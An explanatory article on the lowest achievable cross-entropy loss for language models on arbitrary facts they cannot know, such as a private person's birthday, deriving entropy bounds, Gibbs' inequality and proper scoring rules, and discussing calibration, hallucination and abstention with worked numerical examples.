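# The best possible predictions and the minimum loss for language models on facts they cannot know

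## Background: recalling a fact as a prediction problem

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Many people look up facts with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models. Some of those facts are neither stated nor implied in the text the model learned from. The usual example is the birthday of a private person. Only one date is correct, but a model with no record of it can do no better, on average, than spread its probability over the dates that remain possible. Its error on such questions therefore has a minimum, which can be calculated with simple arithmetic and which more training on the same text cannot lower.

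In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for example, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They asked it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Three different dates in three attempts are roughly what a language model's mechanism should produce. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For the opening "So long and thanks for", an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model might give probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller amounts to other tokens. To generate text, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats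 the calculation on the longer text. It answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" gets a high probability, and once "Charles" is in place, so does "Darwin". After a question about an unrecorded birthday, many dates get a little probability each, so repeated attempts are likely to give different dates.

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The program predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to give more probability to the token that came next. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a guessing game from the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in which a player guesses a text piece by piece and hears the right answer after every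 mistake. Nobody labels the statements in the text as true or false. If a birthday never appears in the text, pretraining does not correct wrong guesses about it.

### Scoring a prediction

Pretraining measures how bad a model's predictions are with the cross-entropy loss, also called log loss. This is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many predictions. The probabilities of the other tokens affect the loss only indirectly, because any probability given to them leaves less for the correct one.

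A small case shows how it behaves. Suppose the text so far establishes that a colleague's birthday falls on 3, 4 or 5 May. These are the plausible answers, the ones that remain possible given all the information the predictor has. A model divides its probability as follows:

| Date | Model's probability | Loss if this date is correct, in nats | The same loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
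| 4 May | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.74 |
| 5 May | 0.2 | 1.61 | 2.32 |

Loss is in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Bits are easier to picture because halving the probability assigned to the right answer adds exactly one bit of loss. Machine-learning papers mostly report nats.

If the three dates are equally likely, this model's average loss is 1.17 nats. A model that gave each date a probability of one third would lose 1.10 nats every time, slightly less. One that put 0.98 on 3 May and 0.01 on each of the others would lose almost nothing when 3 May was right and 4.61 nats when it was not, for an average of 3.08. Being confident without information therefore raises the average loss, and the loss on a single answer grows without limit as the probability given to the right date approaches zero.

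An answer often spans several tokens. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the loss on a fact is the sum of the losses on its answer's tokens. A model that gives 0.1 to "June" and then 0.04 to "15" gives June 15 a probability of 0.004, for a loss of 2.30 + 3.22 = 5.52 nats. Published losses are usually averaged over tokens instead, a convention Jurafsky and Martin also follow.

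Now suppose that the probabilities in the table are the true ones: over many questions just like this, the answer is 3 May half the time, 4 May three times in ten and 5 May twice in ten. The model's average loss is then 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61, or 1.03 nats. This quantity is the entropy of the answers, the expected loss of a predictor that states their true probabilities:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

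Here p(a) is the true probability of answer a, and the sum runs over all plausible answers. If there are K equally likely answers, the entropy is log K, which gives the 1.10 nats above for three dates. Entropy is also the lowest expected loss that any predictor can reach with the same information, as we prove below.

### Subjects, relations and answers

Researchers who study factual recall usually break a fact into three parts. In the fact that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, Obama is the subject, "born in" is the relation and Honolulu is the answer. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) uses fill-in prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in" and counts a model as knowing the fact if its most probable word is correct. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) uses the same three parts and notes that the most probable token may be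 only the beginning of the answer.

The split is useful because the subject and relation give different information about the answer. The relation alone determines the type of answer, such as a date, a city or a musical instrument, and the subject determines which one is correct. A model that has never encountered a certain person can still use the word "birthday" to put nearly all its probability on dates. Its remaining loss comes from not knowing which date is correct. A test that looks only at the top answer gives the same mark to a model that spreads its probability evenly over the calendar and to one that is almost certain of the wrong day, although the second model has a much higher loss.

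A model can answer some questions by applying a rule instead of recalling a stored answer. If it has learned the rule for addition, it can add numbers that never appeared together in its training text. Spelling and matching parentheses are similar. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary published alongside the paper, contrasts two ways of labelling photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to label them "cat" or "dog" because cats resemble one another. If the labels are the pets' birthdays, no algorithm, however advanced, will label new photographs accurately.

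A birthday is an arbitrary fact, one that a model cannot infer from other facts or from a rule, so the model must see it and store it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) defines arbitrary facts as those where the correct answer to each question is chosen at random, with every plausible answer equally likely and every question independent of the others. Under this definition, knowing a million birthdays does not help a model predict another. Real facts are often partly predictable (a surname may shift the odds on a birthplace without settling it), but the definition isolates the part that a model has to memorise.

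An arbitrary fact can still be well known. There is no rule for working out a capital's name from its country's name, so capitals are largely arbitrary. But Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get them wrong, because the training text repeats them so often.

### Four reasons for a missing answer

The simplest reason a model cannot know a fact is that the fact was never in its training data. For example, someone's birthday may be recorded only in a parish register and a few family diaries. Adding the register to the training data or the prompt would fix the problem.

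A model can also fail to learn a fact that is in its training data. Kalai and colleagues discuss the titles of books and articles, which models have been notorious for inventing even though real titles tend to recur across web pages, CVs and reference lists. They suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text. A model's size also limits how many facts it can store. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) builds on a result by Nichani and colleagues, who showed that a shallow transformer (a small version of the network design behind current language models) can store a number of facts nearly proportional to its number of parameters. We can infer little from this about the exact capacity of a large network, but some limit of this sort must exist, because a finite set of numbers can hold only a finite amount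 of information.

Other questions have answers that are not yet determined. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no further text or training would justify predicting heads with a probability other than 50 per cent. The survey calls this aleatoric uncertainty, the standard term, and contrasts it with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more information can reduce.

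Neither name fits encrypted messages well. Kalai and colleagues (2025) consider a model that must answer questions of the form "What is the decryption of h?" without the secret key. Each question has a fixed answer, and given enough examples of messages paired with their encrypted forms, a predictor with unlimited computing power could try every key until one matched the examples. If the encryption is secure, no real predictor can do this, so the answer might as well be random to it.

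*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) works out how large this gap can be. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. If the seed is 256 bits and the output is a million, the output has an entropy of 256 bits for a predictor with unlimited computation, since only the seed is uncertain. For a predictor with a realistic limit on its running time, the best achievable loss is close to a million bits, assuming that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. So the lowest reachable loss depends on how much a predictor can compute as well as on what it has seen. Computation hardly matters for birthdays, because a date can't be calculated from a name.

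We can't tell from the loss alone which of these reasons applies. Imagine four yes-or-no questions, each with even odds for the predictor: whether a stranger's house number is even, whether the house number is even for someone whose address appeared once in training but left nothing the model can recall, whether tomorrow's coin will land heads, and whether an encrypted message begins with a 1. A model that assigns probability one half to each answer has a loss of 0.69 nats, or one bit, on each question.

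Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a second model to try to separate uncertainty caused by missing knowledge from uncertainty inherent in the text. The word that follows "Vänern is the largest lake in" is close to certain for anyone who knows Swedish geography, whereas many words could follow "Vänern is". A small model may be unsure in both places. The researchers ran the same text through a much larger model and, where the larger one was confident, attributed the small model's uncertainty to missing knowledge. They then trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the small model's internal activity alone. The classifiers scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the small model's internal state holds some information about the source of its uncertainty that the size of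 the uncertainty does not show. But the labels depend on what the larger model knows. A private person's birthday would leave both models unsure, so the method would treat it as inherently unpredictable, like a coin toss. The researchers acknowledge this limitation for anything that the larger model also doesn't know.

### Calibration, hallucination and abstention

A model that doesn't know an answer can still state its uncertainty accurately. It is calibrated if the probabilities it states match the frequencies with which it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the statistician Philip Dawid's classic example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast of rain. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every day is also calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.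 Similarly, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 equally likely dates is calibrated.

Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it adjusts them to reduce the loss. If the answers that a model gives a 10 per cent probability were right only 5 per cent of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced as if it were fact, such as the dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday. Some researchers instead use the term for any output supported by neither the training data nor the prompt. A birthday guessed at random that happens to be correct is a hallucination only in the second sense, because it is unsupported but true. Calibration does not prevent hallucination, because a calibrated model that picks its answer from all dates with equal probability will state a false one nearly every time.

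Instead of guessing, a model can abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A language model assigns this phrase a probability, as it does any other continuation, and pretraining raises that probability only to the extent that similar phrases follow similar questions in the training text. Abstention is easy to overdo. A program that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would have a very high loss on ordinary text.

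How often a model abstains depends heavily on its training after pretraining. Pretraining alone produces a base model, which only continues text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of instructions and good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one, and then on problems with checkable answers. The last two stages reward the model for its responses rather than for accurate probabilities, and this can make its calibration worse. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues reprints OpenAI's measurements of the 2023 model GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities matched its success rates well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. An assistant's stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to the probabilities that pretraining produced, and comparisons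 with the minimum loss are most direct for a base model.

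## Deriving the best prediction and the minimum loss

### Splitting the expected loss into two parts

Take a question with a finite list of plausible answers. Answer a is correct with probability p(a), and a model gives it probability q(a), so the model's expected loss is −Σ p(a) log q(a). To find out how low this can go, add and subtract Σ p(a) log p(a) and regroup:

−Σ p(a) log q(a) = −Σ p(a) log p(a) + Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

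The first term on the right is the entropy H(p), which doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, written KL(p‖q), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. So the expected loss is the entropy plus the KL divergence.

To show that the entropy is the minimum, we need to show that the KL divergence is never negative. For every positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, because the line x − 1 touches the logarithm's curve there and the curve bends away below it. Put x = q(a)/p(a) for each answer with p(a) above zero, multiply by p(a), and add up:

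−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [q(a) / p(a)] ≤ Σ [q(a) − p(a)] ≤ 0

The last step holds because the true probabilities sum to 1 and the model's probabilities for the same answers sum to at most 1. Equality requires q(a) = p(a) for every answer. By this result, known as Gibbs' inequality, the lowest expected loss is H(p), and only the prediction q = p reaches it (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004, *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*).

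The identity splits the losses we calculated earlier for the three equally likely dates in May into entropy and KL divergence. The model with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 had an average loss of 1.17 nats, of which 1.10 is entropy and 0.07 is KL divergence. The model that put 0.98 on one date had an average loss of 3.08 nats, of which 1.10 is entropy and 1.98 is KL divergence. Better use of the same information can remove the KL divergence, which is the excess loss, but doesn't change the entropy.

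The order of p and q matters. For the overconfident model, KL(p‖q) is 1.98 nats and KL(q‖p) is 0.99. The loss includes KL(p‖q) because the correct answers occur with the true probabilities p, whatever probabilities the model assigns.

### Conditioning on the available information

The probabilities p(a) depend on the information available to the predictor. Let I be all of this information, including the wording of the question, the training text and the prompt. For any value i of I, the proof above applies to the conditional probabilities p(a | i), so these are the best prediction. The minimum loss is the average of the entropies of these conditional distributions, weighted by how often each i occurs. This average is the conditional entropy H(A | I), where A is the answer. Shannon defined it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

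Suppose a birthday is equally likely to be any of 365 dates, ignoring 29 February, and that the predictor learns the month. If the month is May, 31 dates remain and the entropy is log 31, or 3.43 nats. If it is February, 28 dates remain and the entropy is 3.33 nats. The weighted average over the twelve months is 3.42 nats, compared with 5.90 nats for a predictor that doesn't know the month.

Shannon also proved that extra information never raises the entropy on average, and that it lowers the average entropy unless it is independent of the answer. A particular piece of information can still raise the entropy. For example, a predictor might give one birthday a high probability because of an entry in a parish register. If further information shows that the entry belongs to someone else with the same name, the prediction should become less certain.

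### Two bounds of log K

When K answers are equally likely, we can also derive the minimum without the KL divergence. The average loss is the mean of −log q(a) over the K answers. The function −log is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and Jensen's inequality says that the mean of a convex function's values is at least its value at the mean. Therefore

(1/K) Σ [−log q(a)] ≥ −log [(1/K) Σ q(a)] ≥ −log (1/K) = log K

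A model's loss can exceed this minimum in two ways, one for each inequality. The first inequality is strict if the model spreads its probability unevenly over the plausible answers. The second is strict if the model puts some probability on anything else, such as a word that isn't a date. If it spreads 90 per cent evenly over the dates and puts 10 per cent elsewhere, its loss is log K plus 0.11 nats, because −ln 0.9 is 0.11. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, track this second kind of error separately. Their "relation-only loss" is minus the logarithm of the total probability on answers of the right type, so it is zero for a model that puts all its probability on capitals when the question asks for one, even if it favours the wrong capital.

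The second bound needs no assumption about how likely the answers are. The model's probabilities for K answers add up to at most 1, so at least one answer gets 1/K or less. If that answer is correct, the loss is at least log K. So no prediction can guarantee a loss below log K. The uniform prediction guarantees exactly log K, because its loss is the same whichever answer is correct.

Grünwald and Dawid treat this as a game in which a decision maker chooses q and an opponent called Nature chooses the distribution of the answers from some permitted set. They show that, under general conditions, the decision maker's safest choice is the permitted distribution with the highest entropy. If Nature may choose any distribution over the K answers, this is the uniform distribution. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether guarding against the worst case is a good policy, and they note that it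 has problems. For birthdays, the average loss seems more relevant than the worst case, because nobody chooses people's birthdays to make a language model predict badly.

When K plausible answers are unequally likely, the lowest average loss is their entropy, which is below log K. The average loss therefore doesn't have to be at least log K, though the worst-case loss does. In the earlier example with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the lowest average loss was 1.03 nats, while log 3 is 1.10. The predictor that reaches 1.03 loses 1.61 nats when the least likely date is correct, whereas one that gives all three dates equal probability loses 1.10 whichever is correct.

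### The birthday example

With 365 equally likely dates, the minimum loss is ln 365 = 5.90 nats, or 8.51 bits. The only prediction that reaches it gives every date a probability of 1/365.

Now suppose a model picks one date without any evidence, gives it a probability of 0.9, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the other 364. Its loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 nats if the guess is right and −ln (0.1/364) = 8.20 nats if it is wrong. The guess is right once in 365 times, so the average is

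(1/365) × 0.11 + (364/365) × 8.20 = 8.18 nats

The table shows the result for other levels of confidence, in nats.

| Probability on the guessed date | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Average loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/365 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 6.59 | 6.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 8.20 | 8.18 | 2.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 10.50 | 10.47 | 4.57 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

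A probability of 0.9 would be a good prediction if the evidence supported it. If the guessed date were correct nine times in ten, the same model would have an average loss of only 0.91 nats. It has a lower average loss than the uniform prediction when more than 28 per cent of its guesses are right, but with no evidence only 0.27 per cent are right.

Grünwald and Dawid point out that log loss is essentially the length of a message, so the figure of 8.51 bits can be compared with the length of a code for birthdays. Suppose someone wants to send birthdays as strings of zeros and ones, with no string forming the beginning of another, so that the receiver can tell where each one stops. Eight digits give only 256 strings, too few for 365 dates, and nine give 512, more than necessary. The shortest code uses eight digits for 147 of the dates and nine for the other 218, an average of 8.60. This is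 slightly more than 8.51 because a string can't contain a fraction of a digit. A predictor with an average loss below 8.51 bits would correspond to a code that is too short to exist.

### Why accurate probabilities get the best score

Forecasters studied how to score probabilities long before language models existed. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against the outcome. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's real probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. They write scores as rewards, so higher is better, but most of the recent literature treats them as losses, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Switching between the two reverses the sign but doesn't change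 the theory.

We have already proved that log loss is strictly proper, since this is Gibbs' inequality with the forecaster's own probabilities in place of p. Gneiting and Raftery trace the logarithmic score back at least to a 1952 paper by Good. Brier had proposed another strictly proper score, based on squared errors, in 1950. The name "proper" seems to come from Winkler and Murphy in 1968. McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971) found that every proper score corresponds to a convex function, which gives the expected reward for an honest forecast at each set of beliefs. For the logarithmic score, this function is minus the entropy.

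It is easy to invent a score that rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster's reward is the probability they gave to the correct answer. For the colleague whose birthday is 3, 4 or 5 May with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an honest forecast has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Assigning probability 1 to 3 May has an expected reward of 0.5, so the forecaster does better by claiming to be certain.

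A score based only on whether the most probable answer was correct has a milder fault, because it is proper but not strictly proper. Any forecast that ranks 3 May first has the same expected reward of 0.5, whether it gives that date a probability of 51 or 99 per cent, so a forecaster has no reason to state the probabilities accurately.

Brier's score and log loss are both strictly proper, so they have the same best prediction, but they penalize errors differently. In its usual form, Brier's score is the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, counting the correct answer as 1 and the others as 0. For an unknown birthday, the uniform prediction has an average loss of 0.997, compared with 1.80 for the model that puts 90 per cent on one guess. The highest possible Brier loss is 2, while log loss has no upper limit. Spreading probability evenly over equally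 likely dates is therefore best under either score, but the minimum loss is log K only under log loss.

Gneiting and Raftery also cite a result by Bernardo (1979) about proper scores that, like log loss, use only the probability of the outcome that occurred. Under some regularity conditions, every such score is a logarithm, up to a constant factor and a term the forecaster can't influence.

None of this requires a language model to have beliefs or to want to report them honestly. Gneiting and Raftery describe a corresponding result for fitting models to data. If some setting of a model's parameters gives the true distribution and the score is strictly proper, the parameters with the best average score on a sample approach that setting as the sample grows. With the logarithmic score, this procedure is maximum likelihood estimation, which is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy in pretraining.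 How close a real network gets to the true distribution is an empirical question, because its training text is finite and its training algorithm may not find the best parameters.

### Lucky guesses

A model that puts 90 per cent probability on a randomly chosen date will sometimes be right, and its loss is then 0.11 nats, far below the minimum of 5.90. The minimum still holds because it applies to the expected loss, which averages over the one case in 365 where the date is right and the 364 where it is wrong.

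The measured average over a few people can still fall below the minimum by luck. If the model guesses this way for three people, one correct guess is enough, and the chance of at least one is about 1 in 122. For ten people, it needs at least three correct guesses, and the chance of that is about 1 in 400,000.

Whatever the model's strategy, its chance of beating the total minimum by b bits or more through luck is at most 2^−b. For ten bits, that is 1 in 1,024. The proof uses a product over any number of independent facts, each with K equally likely answers. Each fact contributes a factor of K q(a), where q(a) is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer a. The expected value of each factor is Σ q(a), which is at most 1, so the expected value of the whole product is at most 1 too. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 has a probability of at most 2^−b of reaching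 2^b. The base-2 logarithm of the product is the number of bits by which the model's total loss falls below the total minimum, so the product reaches 2^b exactly when the model beats the minimum by b bits or more.

The single lucky birthday comes close to this limit. It beats the minimum by 8.36 bits. The chance of doing so is at most 1 in 328.5, and the actual chance is 1 in 365. The argument assumes that the model is fixed before anyone looks at the answers. A researcher who tries a thousand models and reports the one with the lowest loss has up to a thousand times the chance of an apparent success.

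### What "population-optimal" means

Statisticians distinguish a model's average loss on a sample from its expected loss over the population the sample comes from. A predictor is population-optimal if it has the lowest possible expected loss. For facts, this definition is ambiguous because it doesn't specify the population or what information the predictor may use. The minimum loss for birthdays can be zero or 5.90 nats, depending on these choices.

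Consider a table of facts with two rows: Ana's birthday is 4 May and Ben's is 5 May. Half the questions are about Ana and half are about Ben. If the table is fixed and the predictor may depend on it in any way, the best predictor answers 4 May for Ana and 5 May for Ben with certainty, and its loss is zero. Kalai and colleagues mention this case, noting that a model identical to the training distribution would make no errors but would need a prohibitive amount of training data. Nichani and colleagues prove that an idealised form of training on a fixed table brings a simplified transformer's loss arbitrarily close to zero. This is consistent with the log K bound because a predictor that may depend on the table can already contain the answers.

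Next, keep the table fixed but let the predictor see only the relation, "birthday", without the name. The best it can do is to state how common each answer is among the subjects. This is the base-rate prediction, which Nichani and colleagues write as

p*(a | r) = Σ p(s | r) · 1(a = a*(s, r))

where r is the relation, the sum runs over subjects s, a*(s, r) is the correct answer for that subject, and the last factor is 1 when a is that answer and 0 otherwise. For Ana and Ben it gives probability one half to each of the two dates, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the relation is "capital" and the subjects are countries, it gives each capital a probability of one divided by the number of countries.

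In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) use the loss of this prediction as a reference level, the "no knowledge baseline". They trained models on invented biographies that gave each person's birthdate, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of residence. A model that knows only how common each value is can at best reach a loss equal to the entropy of the values. They conclude that any model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular individuals. Gibbs' inequality supports this conclusion if the loss is averaged over the whole population, because every prediction that ignores the name then has a loss at or above this entropy.

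In the situation that matters most for unrecorded facts, the predictor has the names and the relation but has learned about the table only from training text, which leaves out some of the rows. Suppose the text gives Ana's birthday but not Ben's, and that each could have been 3, 4 or 5 May. Nine tables were possible at the start. Three remain, one for each date Ben could have, and the text doesn't show which is the real one. If these three are equally likely, the best prediction for Ben is one third on each date, with an expected loss of log 3, or 1.10 nats. A model that gives 5 May a probability of 0.98 has a very low loss on the actual table, where Ben's birthday is 5 May, but its loss on the other two is high enough to make its average loss higher than log 3.

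For any single table, some model happens to contain it and has zero loss, so proving that a loss is unavoidable requires averaging over many possible tables. Nichani and colleagues draw each answer independently and uniformly at random when they prove their lower bounds, and Kalai and colleagues do the same in their definition of arbitrary facts. *The Cost of Compression* (2026), a study of factual errors caused by limited memory, draws its table uniformly from all K^N ways of assigning one of K answers to each of N questions, to isolate facts with no structure to exploit.

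| What the average covers | What the predictor may use | Best prediction for a birthday | Minimum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one fixed table | The whole table | The correct date, with certainty | 0 |
| Questions about one fixed table | The relation only | The share of people with each date | Close to 5.90 nats for a large population with evenly spread birthdays |
| All tables consistent with the training data | The training data, which omit this person | 1/365 for each date | 5.90 nats |

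The last two rows are nearly equal only for large populations. With just Ana and Ben, the base rates give a good deal of information about the table, which is why the relation-only minimum was 0.69 nats rather than 1.10. For 100,000 people with randomly assigned birthdays, the difference is about 0.002 nats.

The argument still works if we treat Ben's birthday as fixed rather than averaging over other dates he could have had. We can instead average over the many people about whom the predictor has equally little information, and whose birthdays differ. Or we can drop the probabilities altogether. If a prediction's average loss over all the possible tables is at least log K, then its loss on at least one of them is at least log K, and the predictor cannot rule that table out. The argument does need the assumption of independence, though. If the training text said that Ana and Ben were twins,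 knowing Ana's birthday would almost settle Ben's, and the minimum would be close to zero.

In their proofs, Nichani and colleagues derive a formula that also covers partial knowledge. For K equally likely answers,

expected loss ≥ log K − I(answer; prediction)

The last term is the mutual information, the average reduction in the answer's entropy from knowing the model's prediction. If the model has learned nothing about the person, this term is zero and the minimum loss is again log K. If it has stored the exact date, the term is log K and the minimum loss is zero. A model that has stored only the month has 2.48 of the 5.90 nats, so its loss is at least 3.42 nats. A model's finite memory also limits the sum of this information over all the facts it has to store.

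## Calculating the minimum for realistic facts

A stranger's birthday is an easy case because the dates are about equally likely and the question gives no hint. Most facts need a little more arithmetic. We can calculate their minimum loss in four steps:

1. List the plausible answers.
2. Weight each answer by how often it is correct in cases that look the same to the predictor.
3. Subtract whatever the question and its context give away.
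4. Separate uncertainty about the fact from uncertainty about the wording, including whether the text states the fact at all.

### Listing and weighting the answers

The list should contain every answer that could be correct and no others. Which answers could be correct depends on the data as well as the question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people, each born on one of 28 days in one of 12 months. That makes 336 possible birthdays and a minimum of ln 336 = 5.82 nats. Zucchet and colleagues picked a day from 1 to 31 whatever the month, so their data includes dates such as 31 February. It has 372 possible birthdays, and the minimum is ln 372 = 5.92 nats.

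For real people, 372 possible dates is seven too many, which makes the calculated minimum 0.02 nats too high. A model that had learned only which dates exist could then get a loss below that minimum and appear to know something about individuals. Counting impossible answers can cause much larger errors. Birth years in the same dataset run from 1900 to 2100, and about half of those are impossible for anyone alive today. Including them would raise the calculated minimum by about ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

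The minimum is much lower when the answers have very unequal probabilities. If one of two answers is correct 90 per cent of the time, the minimum is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33 nats, less than half the 0.69 nats for two equally likely answers. The minimum is easier to picture as an effective number of answers, exp(H), where H is the entropy in nats. This is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same minimum, and for 90/10 odds it is 1.38. A problem set from Stanford's *EE276* (2026), an information theory course, calls this quantity the "effective alphabet size" and writes it as 2^H, with H in bits. Language researchers usually call it perplexity, a term that *Source codes in human communication* (2019) traces to a 1977 paper by Bahl and colleagues.

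Suppose half the people in a country's records were born in the capital and the rest were born in 100 other towns, with equal numbers in each. There are 101 plausible birthplaces, but the minimum loss is 3.00 nats, so the effective number of birthplaces is 20.

Mild differences in weight hardly change the minimum, so 5.90 nats is a good figure for real birthdays even if births are somewhat seasonal. If we include 29 February at a quarter of the usual weight, there are 366 plausible birthdays and the effective number is 365.6, but the minimum still rounds to 5.90 nats. If half the dates were 10 per cent more common than average and the other half 10 per cent less common, the minimum would fall by 0.005 nats.

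Weights taken from incomplete records may be wrong. One safeguard is to treat the weights as a prediction and measure their average loss on a fresh sample of answers. Apart from sampling error, the true minimum is at or below this measured loss.

### Subtracting clues

A clue lowers the minimum by the mutual information between the clue and the answer:

I(A; C) = H(A) − H(A | C)

Here A is the answer, C is the clue, and H(A | C) is the conditional entropy. For example, the clue could be that the birthday DeepSeek-V3 got wrong is in autumn. If autumn means September to November, 91 dates remain and the minimum drops from 5.90 to 4.51 nats. The difference is 1.39 nats, or 2 bits, because the clue narrows the date to a quarter of the year.

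A question about a person nearly always includes their name, which is a clue to facts such as nationality. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) compared six neural networks trained to predict nationality from names with six ways of prompting large language models. The language models were more accurate, and when they got the nationality wrong they often still had the right region. If there are 50 equally likely nationalities, ten in each of five regions, the minimum loss without a clue is ln 50 = 3.91 nats. A name that always revealed the region would lower it by ln 5 = 1.61 nats. If the name indicates the right region only 80 per cent of the time, and the other regions are equally likely when it is wrong, the reduction is 0.83 nats, about half as much.

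First names also give information about age. Silver and McCann (2014), in *How to Tell Someone's Age When All You Know Is Their Name*, combined American records of baby names with life tables to estimate the ages of living people with each name. Half of all Brittanys were between 19 and 25, while the middle half of Josephs were between 21 and 56. These ranges give rough minimums for the loss. If all ages from 0 to 99 were equally likely, the minimum would be 4.61 nats. For Brittany, a quarter of the probability is below 19, half is between 19 and 25, and a quarter is above 25. Spreading each share evenly over its ages gives 3.82 nats, the highest entropy that fits those figures. The same calculation for Joseph gives 4.53 nats. Knowing that someone is named Brittany therefore reduces the effective number of ages from 100 to at most 46, while knowing that someone is named Joseph reduces it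 only to about 93. The mutual information between name and age is the average of such reductions in entropy over all names, weighted by how common each name is.

The best prediction can put little probability near the middle of the range. The median age of people named Violet was 47, but only about 4 per cent were within five years of that age, while a quarter were under 4 and another quarter were over 78. Knowing that someone is named Brittany helps predict the year of birth but not the day and month, for which the minimum loss stays at about 5.90 nats.

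A model can't always use the clues it is given. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, made one set of artificial biographies in which a simple rule gave the birth month from the first name. This lowers the minimum for the month from ln 12 = 2.48 nats to zero. In another set, they gave each person a tag with 12 possible values, computed by scrambling the name with a hash function. The name determines the tag just as completely, but their models never learned the connection. For a predictor that can't work out the hash, the minimum loss on a new person's tag is still 2.48 nats.

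### Answers with several tokens

A date usually takes more than one token. The chain rule for entropy splits its minimum between them:

H(month, day) = H(month) + H(day | month)

For 365 equally likely birthdays, these are the 2.48 nats for the month and 3.42 for the day that we found earlier. We always calculate the loss on the day with the correct month already in place, even if the model gave that month a low probability. If the text puts the day before the month, the shares change to 3.43 nats for the day and 2.47 for the month, but the total stays the same.

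The total is also the same however the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) divides the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li note that GPT-2's tokenizer may treat a year such as 1991 as one token, while LLaMA's splits it into four digits. Suppose the years run from 1900 to 2099, all equally likely. The minimum is ln 200 = 5.30 nats if the year is a single token. If it is split into four digits, the minimum is 0.69 nats for the first digit, zero for the second, which the first determines, and 2.30 for each of the last two, which again adds up to 5.30.

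Splitting the loss this way can show which part of an answer a model has not learned. In some of Paudel and Sheshappanavar's full-precision models, the losses on the day and year had fallen to 0.48 and 0.29 nats, while the loss on the month was still slightly above 2.48.

### Why the average loss hides facts

Averaging the loss over all tokens makes it hard to see whether a model knows a fact. Suppose a sentence of 20 tokens states a birthday. If every other token is perfectly predictable, a model that doesn't know the birthday has an average loss of 5.90/20, or about 0.3 nats per token. Ordinary sentences are less predictable. If the other tokens have a total loss of 36 nats, the average is 2.09 nats per token for a model that doesn't know the birthday and 1.80 for one that does. If only one sentence in a thousand states a birthday, learning all the birthdays lowers the overall average by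 about 0.0003 nats per token.

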